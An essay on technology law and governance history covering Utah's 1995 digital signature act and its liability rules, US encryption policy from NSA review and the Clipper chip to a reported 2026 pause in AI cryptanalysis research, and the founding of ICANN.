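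Licensing was voluntary, but the act gave its main benefits only to licensed authorities and the people who used them. A licensed authority had to run a trustworthy computer system, undergo an annual audit and, unless it was a financial institution, post a bond or letter of credit. In exchange, a signature it certified met any legal requirement for a signature, and the act limited the authority's liability. An authority that followed the prescribed procedures was not liable for a forged signature. One that failed to check a customer's identity properly was liable for no more than the "recommended reliance limit", a dollar amount stated in the certificate, and never for punitive damages or lost profits.

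The act required key holders to take reasonable care, but it did not define reasonable care or limit their liability for failing to take it. It instructed judges to presume that a signature matching a valid certificate from a licensed authority belonged to the person named in the certificate, and that this person had intended to sign.

### A stolen key and a $10,000 order

Suppose a hacker's virus copies Susan's private key from her computer, and the hacker uses it to sign an order for $10,000 of goods, then vanishes. Susan revokes her certificate as soon as she finds out, but the merchant wants to be paid.

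Under the Utah Act, the court presumes that Susan signed. Because the act also gave certified signatures the standing of notarised ones, Biddle concluded that she would need clear and convincing evidence to rebut that presumption. With an ink signature, she could generally overcome it just by denying that the signature was hers. She must also show that she took reasonable care of the key, and a judge would have to decide whether failing to stop a virus was careless. She owes the full $10,000 if she loses, and the merchant bears the loss if she wins. The certification authority owes nothing in either case, provided it followed the rules when it issued the certificate.

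If the hacker had stolen Susan's credit card number instead, federal law would have limited her liability to $50, even if she had been careless, and the card issuer would have had to prove that she authorised the charge. For electronic transfers from a bank account, the limit was also $50 in most cases but could rise to $500 if she was slow to report the problem.

In Biddle's version of the example, the hacker signs an electronic cheque on Susan's bank account. Biddle argued that federal law would then probably override Utah's and restore the $50 limit. The Bar Association's draft guidelines stated that a private key was not an "access device" and so fell outside the federal rule. Biddle found this unpersuasive and cited a 1994 book by Baum, the committee's chair, in which a Treasury official thought the rule would probably cover signatures made with a card. An order for goods, however, involves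 no bank transfer, so the Utah Act would apply in full.

The drafters had a serious argument for treating keys differently from cards. They wrote that nobody can stop a forger from imitating an ink signature, but in nearly all cases the key holder alone can prevent a digital forgery by keeping the key safe. A holder who risks only $50 has less reason to protect the key. Biddle accepted part of this and added that certification authorities, unlike card issuers, could not spread fraud losses across fees on each purchase. But keys can leak through no fault of the holder. In September 1995, two graduate students at Berkeley found a flaw in Netscape's web browser that let them decrypt supposedly secure messages in seconds. The Utah Act placed no duty on the makers of such software.

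Biddle also worried about certification authorities' own keys. Someone who stole one could forge certificates in any number of names, and the guaranty would cover the victims' losses only up to its amount. The victims could sue for the rest, but a sensible owner would have kept few other assets in the company. Authorities would therefore spend too little on protecting the most valuable keys in the system.

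Biddle proposed that an expert arbitrator divide losses according to fault among the key holder, the certification authority, the software maker and the operator of the database that published the certificate. A careless consumer might owe $500 and a reckless one $5,000. If nobody was at fault, the recipient would bear the loss, because they had chosen to rely on the signature and could have telephoned to check.

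### Biddle and Melling

Biddle's early criticism was fairly friendly. *Digital Signature Legislation*, in an e-mail version from February 1996 (Biddle 1996), called the act "a step in the right direction" and asked legislators to reconsider its treatment of liability, privacy and cost. A year later, Biddle's objections were broader. *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*, a list of ten policy questions on FindLaw, opens by asking whether legislation is necessary at all. It also repeats a commentator's summary of the consumer's position: "Grandma chooses a poor password and loses her house."

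In *Legislating Market Winners* (1997), Biddle opposed digital signature laws like Utah's. Supporters of these laws reasoned that nobody would start a certification authority while its liability was uncertain and possibly enormous, so legislators had to define and limit that liability before Internet commerce could flourish. Biddle replied that this wrote into law one business model, in which an authority vouches for strangers to other strangers, and that the market would not have produced it. He argued that other models could avoid the liability problem and that legislators should remove only specific obstacles to electronic commerce. He also suspected that such bills kept appearing partly because the infrastructure suited advocates of key escrow, in which a third party holds keys that let the government read encrypted messages.

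Thomas Melling answered in the same journal with *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, which defended Washington State's version of the law. Melling argued that a statute does not pick a winner if it only sets default rules, which people can replace by private contract. He conceded that Washington should strengthen its protection of consumers against fraudulent signatures.

Melling's reply works well where the parties can negotiate. Two companies that trade every week can write their own terms, but the laws were mainly for people who had never dealt with each other. VeriSign, a commercial authority, was trying to bind merchants it had never met through terms on its website, and Biddle doubted that this formed a contract. If it did not, ordinary contract and tort law would govern the merchant's claim, whatever VeriSign preferred. Consumers rarely negotiate terms. Some of Utah's rules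 were also mandatory. An authority could not waive its identity checks, and a customer who gave it false information, even through negligence, could not contract out of compensating it. Melling's argument is therefore stronger against the charge of picking winners than against the charge about consumers, on which Melling made some concessions.

### The copies

In April 1996 Utah officials handed out copies of the act at a "model legislation" session of the Council of State Governments. The director of the state's information technology commission told the Deseret News, "Everyone is now saying the standard is in place." The newspaper listed Oregon, Hawaii, Washington, California, Georgia, Chile and Germany among the places that had used the act as a blueprint or were doing so.

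Biddle's article reports that California had passed a narrower law of a different type from Utah's, and that bills had died in committee in Oregon and, in March 1996, in Georgia. Arizona amended its bill so heavily that it no longer followed Utah's. Washington and Hawaii enacted versions, though Hawaii based its text on Utah's original 1995 act, which Utah had already revised. *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs* (Scoville, 1999) reports that by 1999 at least six states had comprehensive laws that also regulated certification authorities.

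Washington's drafters probably worked from the Utah committee's draft of the 1996 amendments, which Utah had published with a commentary in November 1995, and not from the law that Utah's legislators passed. One clause in the committee's draft referred to "that subscriber". The Utah legislature changed the words to "the signer" at the last minute, but the Washington bill kept "that subscriber".

### The technology-neutral laws of 2000

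The law that displaced Utah's also came from specialists. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a long-established body that drafts statutes for the states to adopt, wrote the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which Utah enacted in 2000. UETA requires no particular technology. Utah's version defines an electronic signature as any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it, so a typed name at the end of an e-mail can qualify.

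UETA also deals with Susan's stolen key more simply. Under the Utah provision in Justia's *2012 Utah Code* (2012), an electronic signature belongs to a person "if it was the act of the person". The merchant could use any evidence to show that Susan signed, including the reliability of the security procedure, but the section creates no presumption that she did. UETA's drafters dropped licences and reliance limits but kept something close to Melling's principle, since the parties may vary most of the act's provisions by agreement.

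Congress passed a similar federal law, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. Wittie and Winn's *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-SIGN Legislation and the UETA* explains that the president signed it on 30 June 2000 and that most of it took effect on 1 October. E-SIGN's preemption clause spares states with the official UETA. According to the Washington State Legislature's summary, other state laws may survive only if they are consistent with E-SIGN and do not give greater legal effect to a specific technology. The Utah Digital Signature Act had been written to give a specific technology greater legal effect.

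Utah's governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006, eleven years and a day after the act became law. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the act's conflict with the neutral laws of 2000 and the technology's failure to catch on in the state. Washington did not repeal its version until 2019.

### Why hardly anyone used it

The neutral laws of 2000 cannot explain why people ignored digital signatures in the first place. In early 2001, a few months after E-SIGN took effect, Winn judged in *The Emperor's New Clothes* (2001) that the number of Internet contracts made in reliance on certificates was trivially small, "if not actually zero". Utah's act had been in force for over five years by then. Those laws made Utah's act legally awkward to keep and gave legislators a replacement.

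Biddle's explanation, that consumers would refuse a system with unlimited liability, is plausible but hard to prove. Consumers already had a good alternative in credit cards, which limited their liability to $50. But certificates for signing contracts also failed in places that had never adopted Utah's liability rules, so those rules were probably not the deciding factor.

The drafters believed that legal uncertainty was holding back certification authorities, but commercial authorities appeared without a special statute and found plenty of customers for another product, the server certificate. Winn cites a report that VeriSign had installed more than 25,000 server certificates at financial institutions since 1998, against about 345 client certificates. A server certificate helps a web browser confirm that it has reached the right site and set up a secure connection, and the person browsing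 signs nothing. Few people wanted the kind of certificate that the Utah Act was mainly meant to encourage, one that an individual could use to sign contracts with strangers.

Winn blamed much of this on the word "signature". Many contracts need no signature, and courts have long accepted other evidence that people meant to be bound. A matching digital signature proves that someone used a private key on some computer. Whether the right person used it, and intended to make a contract, depends on the security of the computer and the habits of the people around it. Before software could automatically accept orders from strangers, companies would also have had to agree on a standard way to describe what each employee could commit them to.

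Online shopping also grew without certificates. In 1996 Utah's digital signature coordinator expected the average consumer to encounter the technology when buying a parka over the Internet. The book chapter *Open Policy Issues* notes that people were already doing substantial business on the web that year with ordinary credit cards, even though the cards could be forged. Digital signatures did find a use among parties who already had a relationship, but these parties could set their own rules by contract and had little need for a statute designed for strangers. Electricity companies, for example, used certificates to reserve capacity on transmission lines, under a system that federal regulators had set up.

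Commercial interest helped the idea last. Winn thought that most promoters had a financial motive but were not charlatans, and that people who doubted the technology risked looking ignorant. Much of the press coverage recycled press releases. Some writers also mistook a statute's description of a business practice for evidence that businesses had adopted it, so the Utah Act itself came to count as evidence that digital signatures were succeeding.

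The consumer losses that Biddle feared seem to have remained hypothetical. In 1999 Scoville knew of no case in which a court had ruled on the validity of a cryptographically signed message, and so few signatures were in use that there was little for anyone to steal. The larger loss was probably the money and effort that, in Winn's account, countless individuals and organisations spent trying to make a security technique serve as a signature.

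## How did cryptographers defeat plans for access to encrypted messages?

Public key cryptography, which Utah's drafters wanted people to use for signing documents, also lets two strangers exchange secret messages. That use alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects the government's own. *Unlocking the Key to Authority* (Seifert, 2000) describes encryption as a technology that military and intelligence services monopolised until the 1970s.

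Over the next two decades the government tried first to control what academics published and then to keep a way into encrypted messages. Neither attempt succeeded in the form officials proposed. Cryptographers wrote hardly any of the resulting law. They published reasons why the proposals would not work, while software companies lobbied and civil liberties groups sued.

### Review before publication

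In 1975 the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding research on cryptography. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, reports that the NSA claimed the sole right to fund such research. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for the claim, but the foundation later agreed to let the NSA review the proposals it received.

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warned the institute that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break arms export law, which covered cryptography. He gave only his home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the symposium went ahead, and professors presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would provide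 legal support. NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. But in 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented or face a fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June, after protests.

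NSA's legal position was weak. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded in a memo that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas, but the memo was not binding. Inman asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to find a compromise, and in 1980 it set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists, university administrators and NSA's general counsel. NSA proposed a statute that would have made it a crime to publish some cryptographic work without a licence. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

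In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial instead. An author would send a manuscript to NSA and to a journal at the same time. NSA would return it promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still ignore the result and publish.

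Davida was the only member to dissent. He opposed any restraint because, in his view, nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through the scheme by 1982, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. NSA objected to only two of them, and the parties settled both cases. Pierce repeated a 1982 judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme, which seems too harsh given Wallerstein's count. The scheme was still running in 1996, and the compulsion that Davida feared had not come. That year the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* reported few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research.

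NSA was not satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published, and the scheme could not prevent this because authors could ignore it. In 1989 NSA objected to a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox. The programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and distributed it on the Internet. Davida told the *New York Times* that NSA had "bullied the academic community", as quoted in MDWiki's *George Davida*.

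### The Clipper chip

By then the government's main concern was moving from papers to products. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that it meant to sell widely, and officials feared that such devices would defeat court-authorised wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA algorithm. It relied on key escrow and was to work as follows:

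1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. Two federal agencies each held one part of that key, so neither could use it alone.
2. When two people began a call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key and used it to scramble the conversation.
3. The chip also sent a short block of data, the "law enforcement access field". This contained the serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
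4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would read the serial number with special equipment and request both parts of the permanent key. They could then unlock the temporary key, and with it the conversation.

The government did not ask Congress for a law. Froomkin's *Lessons Learned Too Well* (2011) explains that officials had no statutory power to ban strong encryption, no political consensus for a new statute and a possible First Amendment problem. They had the Pentagon's buying power and export controls, which made rival products slow and expensive to sell abroad. Since companies could formally choose whether to make, sell or use the Clipper chip, the plan avoided a direct constitutional test.

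Almost all the written comments that the National Institute of Standards and Technology received opposed the plan. The institute still adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the telephones.

### One flaw and two reports

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested an early device that used the same escrow system. The receiving chip checked whether the access field looked valid, but the check was so short that a user could find a field that passed in less than an hour by trying random ones. The message would still be properly encrypted, but the police could not use the field to read it.

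The *New York Times* put Blaze's finding on its front page in June 1994. An NSA official replied that anyone who wanted to evade a wiretap would choose a simpler method. That was probably true, but it did not help the government, because critics had argued all along that criminals would use other encryption. A longer check would have fixed the flaw, so it did not rule out escrow, and the trick was too slow for most telephone calls. But the flaw showed that NSA's designers could make a mistake that one outsider would find, and after that it was harder to ask the public to trust a secret design.

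The following month Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration would look for alternatives to Clipper for computer networks. Cantwell, whose district near Seattle was home to Microsoft, had sponsored a bill to loosen export controls, so Gore had reasons to compromise besides Blaze's finding.

Congress had also asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for a study. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the committee, and its members included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of NSA, so nobody could easily dismiss them as activists. In 1996 they recommended that no law should bar Americans from making or using any form of encryption, and that the government should test escrow on its own systems before promoting it. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reports that they also wanted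 looser export controls. The council cautioned, however, that ending the controls would not by itself secure foreign markets for American encryption products.

The administration now proposed that private companies hold the keys, and called this "key recovery". In May 1997 eleven specialists, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, responded with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They pointed out that a business may need a spare key to its stored files but has almost no reason to recover the key to a telephone call that has ended. The police wanted keys to both, within two hours at any time of day and without the user's knowledge.

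A system that met those demands would need organisations to hold enormous numbers of keys and check requests from thousands of police forces at short notice. Those organisations would be obvious targets for thieves and spies. The software would be more complicated, so it would contain more mistakes. Users could no longer protect old messages by destroying each key after use. The specialists argued that nobody knew how to build a safe system on that scale, though they did not prove it was impossible. This left officials to produce a design that could survive examination.

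### Rival bills and looser export controls

In the mid-1990s most products with keys longer than 40 bits still counted as munitions, although 40-bit keys were already weak. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less severe export list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. The change did not immediately speed up approvals. In U.S. Congress' *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997), a witness from the telecommunications company Qualcomm described an application that had waited 42 days at the State Department when the rules changed. State returned it without a decision, and Commerce took another 42 days to approve it.

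Congress considered two opposing bills in 1997. Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom through Encryption Act would have protected Americans' right to use any encryption, prohibited mandatory escrow and loosened export controls. Senators John McCain and Bob Kerrey's Secure Public Networks Act would have kept tighter export limits and used federal purchasing and other incentives to spread key recovery. It would also have tied key recovery to government-registered certification authorities, the businesses that digital signature statutes were meant to create.

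The House bill then changed from committee to committee. At the urging of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Intelligence Committee replaced it with a text that would have banned the sale in the United States of new encryption products that lacked a means of immediate access. Two weeks later the Commerce Committee voted 35 to 16 against a similar amendment. None of the five committee versions reached the House floor, and the Senate never voted on the McCain–Kerrey bill.

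The administration gave way without Congress passing a law. In September 1999 it announced that it would drop most of the export limits, and it issued new rules in January 2000. Companies could then sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review.

Companies probably had the most influence on when the administration loosened export controls on encryption. They could show lost sales, and Goodlatte's 1999 bill had more than 250 sponsors by then, a majority of the House. Cryptographers had made key recovery hard to defend, so the administration had little to offer Congress in place of looser controls.

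Civil liberties groups challenged the policy in court and in public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the export rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the new rules took effect before it did. The foundation also built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours in 1998, which undermined official assurances that such keys were strong enough. Froomkin attributes the defeat of the government's plans to privacy activists and a global market that did not want encryption designed to suit American intelligence agencies.

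Exporters still had to submit products for review, could not sell to embargoed countries, and needed a licence for some sales to foreign governments. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 also continued to require telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks, but not to decrypt messages to which they held no key.

### Why evidence could not settle the argument

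Academic cryptographers trust a cipher when many people have tried to break it and failed. The NSA could not submit its main claims to that kind of test without revealing secrets.

The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government adopted in 1977, shows how hard it was for outsiders to assess NSA's work. NSA had recommended changes to IBM's design, and outsiders suspected it of planting a weakness. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* was a public summary of a study that remained classified, so sceptics could not check its reasoning. Researchers later learned that some of the changes had strengthened the cipher against a form of attack not widely known in the 1970s. The critics were wrong about those changes but right that the shorter key made the cipher considerably weaker.

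The government let five outside experts examine Clipper's secret algorithm, and they reported no significant weakness. One of them, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, became the chip's best-known academic defender. Other cryptographers had to trust the panel's report. The panel had reviewed the algorithm, but the flaw Blaze found was in the escrow mechanism around it.

Most members of the National Research Council's committee obtained clearances. They concluded that the classified details were not central to the policy argument and that people could debate it reasonably in public. The committee saw many of the secrets and still recommended looser controls, which is the best evidence against the idea that seeing them would have changed critics' minds.

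Britain had a similar argument over encryption in the 1990s. In *Expertise as an Object*, Fletcher compares research at three open institutions with work at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and examines what happens when politicians base decisions on expertise that others cannot see. The FIPR, a British information policy think tank, objected that proposed export rules would require a licence for every e-mail about cryptography sent abroad, and that the officials issuing the licences were unlikely to understand the e-mails.

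The FBI said that encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted and that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even with accurate numbers, people would still have to decide how many unsolved crimes justify a given risk to everyone's messages. The ACM, a professional society for computing, gave the law enforcement, national security and privacy views separate chapters in its study of the Clipper dispute (ACM 1994).

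### The demand returns

After Apple and other companies made strong encryption the default on phones in 2014, the FBI again asked for guaranteed access. In July 2015 fifteen specialists, including most of the 1997 group, published *Keys Under Doormats*. They argued that the risks had grown because far more of the economy now depended on secure systems. They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that provided it to the US government could expect China to demand it too. In October the Obama administration decided not to seek legislation.

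The specialists' strongest evidence came in 2024, when investigators found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telephone companies. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that police had sought under court orders. The breach showed that foreign spies will look for the access that governments require for themselves, although telephone wiretapping systems are not key escrow and a better-protected system might have resisted. In December 2024 American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

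Other governments continued to seek access to encrypted data. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British users. American officials announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but press reports in October described a new order limited to British users. The European Commission planned a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026 to look for ways to give police lawful access without weakening security. In November 2025 EU member states dropped mandatory scanning of private messages from their version of a child protection law, which they then had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

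### A pause on code-breaking research

In 2026 the NSA's old worry about a blockbuster result returned, because AI models had become good at finding weaknesses in ciphers. Companies were still publishing such work in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

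Later findings went to the government instead. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times account that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

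*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, added that Google had also paused. Its unnamed sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers, a right to see significant findings first, and limits on what customers could do with the models. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet, reported them promptly and restricted access to them (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive,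 Sam Altman, was more accommodating, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

In 1981 NSA reviewed finished papers while research continued, but the reported request of 2026 pauses the research itself. The earlier scheme had published terms, an appeal committee and a printed dissent. The public learned of the 2026 pause from anonymous sources, and nobody has described a way to appeal it. Compliance is also easier to obtain, because NSA once had to persuade dozens of academics at different universities, any of whom could publish anyway, and in 2026 it needed the agreement of three companies.

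NSA has a better case now than it had in the 1970s, when much of the academic work gave the public stronger ciphers and so made NSA's eavesdropping harder. The new findings expose weaknesses in systems that people already use, and those people need time to replace them, as NSA has been urging them to do. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies joined eight technology companies in calling for a faster move to ciphers that should resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

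A long pause is harder to justify. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. One of the agency's sources estimated the delay to Anthropic at nearly two months, while some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind. Another source warned that officials might classify the work of non-American cryptographers, who would then lose access to their own results.

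In 1978, the Justice Department had doubts about the government restraining private scientists from publishing. If companies agree to the NSA's requests, as firms could have agreed to use Clipper, no court is likely to rule on whether the government could have forced them to comply.

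## How did Internet engineers come to govern names and addresses?

Unlike the cryptographers who fought the Clipper chip from outside the government, the engineers who managed the Internet's names and addresses had government funding. They ran the system for about 25 years without a statute. When the names became valuable, officials called for a private corporation instead of asking Congress for a law, and the leading engineer and his lawyer set one up.

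### The list at the top

Computers on the Internet find one another by number. In 2016, the number for www.gao.gov was 161.203.16.77. The domain name system translates the name a person types into the number. The person's computer first sends the name to a resolver, a server that the Internet provider usually runs. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries one of 13 root servers, which directs it to the server that lists names ending in .gov. That server directs it to another, which stores the addresses inside gao.gov and returns the number.

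Two organisations cannot both have gao.gov, so somebody has to keep a single list at each level. The top list, called the root, contains only the endings (top-level domains) such as .com and .uk, and the addresses of the servers responsible for them. It had 252 entries in 2000 and more than 1,400 in 2016.

Control of the root file matters mostly because of habit. Froomkin (2000) explained in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that anyone can publish a rival root, and several people have. But almost every resolver ran the same program, which came preset to the 13 official servers, and few operators changed the setting, so most of the world could not see a domain that was missing from the official root. Whoever controlled the root could decide which domain endings existed and impose conditions on the companies that ran them, which those companies passed on to their customers. A government that controlled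 the root could even cut off an enemy country, though Froomkin thought this would work at most once, because foreign operators would immediately stop copying the file.

### Rough consensus and Jon Postel

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes most of the Internet's technical standards. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue, and the group's chair decides when it has reached "rough consensus". Under the IETF's procedures, support from 51% of a group falls short of rough consensus, while 99% is more than enough. The group must answer a technical objection but need not accept it, so one person with a good argument can hold up a draft that many people like. At meetings, chairs often ask people to hum for or against a proposal, then confirm the result on the mailing list. A steering group of senior engineers reviews the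 text, and anyone who thinks the process was unfair can appeal.

David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a 1992 meeting that the engineers rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" meant that a proposal had to work in practice. Clark spoke during a revolt by participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The board above the IETF had just tried to base the next version of Internet addressing on a rival international standard. The participants forced the board to back down and later took away much of its power.

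*Networks and the Social Imagination*, a book chapter on the 1980s, credits the Internet's success partly to this culture of open and informal cooperation. The chapter cautions that friendly collaboration among engineers does not guarantee democracy, since it also flourished inside the Cold War military. Consensus suits standards particularly well because people who dislike a standard can ignore it. It suits names less well because giving a name to one applicant means refusing it to all the others.

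The engineers relied on one person, Jon Postel, to manage names and numbers. Postel was a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, when he began keeping track of the numbers that network programs used. In 1972 he wrote, "I propose that there be a czar (me?)". He took the work with him to the University of Southern California, where it became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). IANA was a name for a few people working on a Defense Department research contract, and it had no legal existence. Postel and a colleague, Joyce Reynolds, defined most of the early top-level domains. Postel also chose who would run each country's domain, generally picking the first competent person who asked and had the support of local users.

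In the foreword to Radu's *Negotiating Internet Governance* (2019), Thomas Biersteker calls the early arrangement a classic example of private authority. That describes how Postel made decisions, but the Defense Department paid for his work. Few people cared about this government role while names were free and plentiful. Postel's published policy of 1994 dealt with trademarks in two short paragraphs. In a dispute, the registry would only give the parties each other's contact details.

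### New domains and the 1997 memorandum

From 1993 Network Solutions registered names in .com, .org and .net under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. In 1995 the foundation let it charge $50 a year per name. Speculators soon registered companies' trademarks as names and offered to sell them back, and Network Solutions, afraid of lawsuits, froze names that matched someone else's trademark. According to *Department of Commerce* (2000), a legal opinion by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the company invoked its dispute policy 166 times in the last months of 1995 and 745 times in 1996.

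Postel wanted to end the monopoly by adding as many as 150 new top-level domains in a year, but his proposal did not win enough support. In late 1996 IANA and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the IETF, organised the International Ad Hoc Committee to write a more modest plan. Its members included engineers, trademark specialists and representatives of international agencies. The committee proposed seven new domains, including .firm and .web, which many competing companies would sell through one shared, non-profit registry based in Switzerland. The committee's sponsors turned the plan into a memorandum of understanding, which organisations signed in Geneva in the spring of 1997.

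Many groups opposed the memorandum. Network Solutions stood to lose its monopoly. Entrepreneurs had already set up their own versions of some of the new domains and expected to run them for profit. Trademark owners feared having to police seven more domains. European officials thought the plan too American, while the US State Department complained that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had hosted the signing without authority from its member governments.

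The engineers also lacked the power to carry out their plan. In March 1997 a company later known as Name.Space asked Network Solutions to add some 530 domains to the root, and sued when it refused. Network Solutions asked Postel's office, IANA, for instructions. IANA replied that it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create domains without a consensus of the Internet community. Network Solutions then asked the National Science Foundation, which ordered it in June not to add any domains. On 1 July President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatize the management of names and open it to competition. The signatories of the memorandum had a plan and willing sellers, but the government controlled Network Solutions, which edited the root file.

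### The redirection of January 1998

In late January 1998 Postel e-mailed operators of root servers that neither Network Solutions nor the government ran, asking them to copy the root from his own machine in California instead of the company's machine in Virginia. Most did so simply because he asked. Users noticed nothing because his copy was identical, but the change would have let him add domains himself.

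Accounts differ on how many operators were involved and when. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012), Postel wrote to eight of the 12 other operators and they complied. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported at the time that he had reconfigured five servers. It later gave the starting date as 23 January, but Froomkin dates the e-mail to 28 January, two days before the government published its own plan. Froomkin suggests that Postel may have known what the plan was likely to contain.

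Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser in charge of the policy, telephoned Postel and told him to reverse the change. Postel did, and described the episode as a test. Magaziner later claimed to have warned him of criminal charges, though Froomkin could not identify a law that Postel had broken. In public, Magaziner said that IANA was within its rights. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked* pointed out that Postel's e-mail had announced a step in a "transition" and had not mentioned a test. The same contributor had a taped interview in which Magaziner recalled that Postel suggested the word "test" to save face. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) reproduced Associated Press reports in which a Commerce Department official was "very concerned" that nobody had consulted the government.

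The operators' compliance shows how much they trusted Postel personally, but that trust gave him little power against the government, which recovered control of the root with one telephone call.

### From the Green Paper to ICANN

On 30 January the Commerce Department released its proposal, known as the Green Paper, as a draft regulation. The public sent more than 650 comments, many of them hostile. Froomkin argues that the department had no power to issue such a rule, because the laws it cited let it study and recommend telecommunications policy but not regulate domain names.

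In June the government published the White Paper instead, a statement of policy with no legal force. The government was prepared to make an agreement with a new non-profit corporation, based in the United States and run by an international board with no government officials on it. The White Paper listed four principles: stability, competition, "bottom-up" private coordination and representation of Internet users. It called for safeguards against capture by "a self-interested faction". The government also expected the corporation to provide an alternative to the courts for cases where people were accused of registering other firms' trademarks in bad faith.

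Two groups tried to meet the request. One, which Network Solutions helped start, held open meetings in Reston (Virginia), Geneva, Singapore and Buenos Aires, but its final meeting never took place. Meanwhile, Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, wrote the papers for ICANN in private. Postel sent them to the department on 2 October 1998. The department received four other proposals and allowed ten days for public comment on all five. One expert complained to GAO that the department had chosen Postel's group in advance.

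By ICANN's account, Postel picked the interim board after asking for suggestions. He told Congress that he looked for people of high reputation who had stayed out of the arguments over names. They were therefore neutral, but few knew much about the system. The first chair, the publisher and investor Esther Dyson, was widely respected but new to the subject. Postel was to supply the expertise as chief technical officer, but he died on 16 October, before the department had accepted the plan, and the new corporation lost most of the trust it had counted on.

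On 25 November 1998 the Department of Commerce signed *MoU ICANN 1998* (1998), a memorandum of understanding in which ICANN's stated purposes included policy on new domains. The two were formally meant to design and test a way of handing the domain name system to the private sector, but in practice ICANN tested the arrangement by running the system. Network Solutions resisted ICANN's authority for another year. The department told a House committee in 1999 that the company expected to run its domains without government supervision once its agreement ended. In November 1999, under heavy pressure, the company recognised ICANN's authority and promised not to launch a rival root. In return it kept the .com registry for at least four more years.

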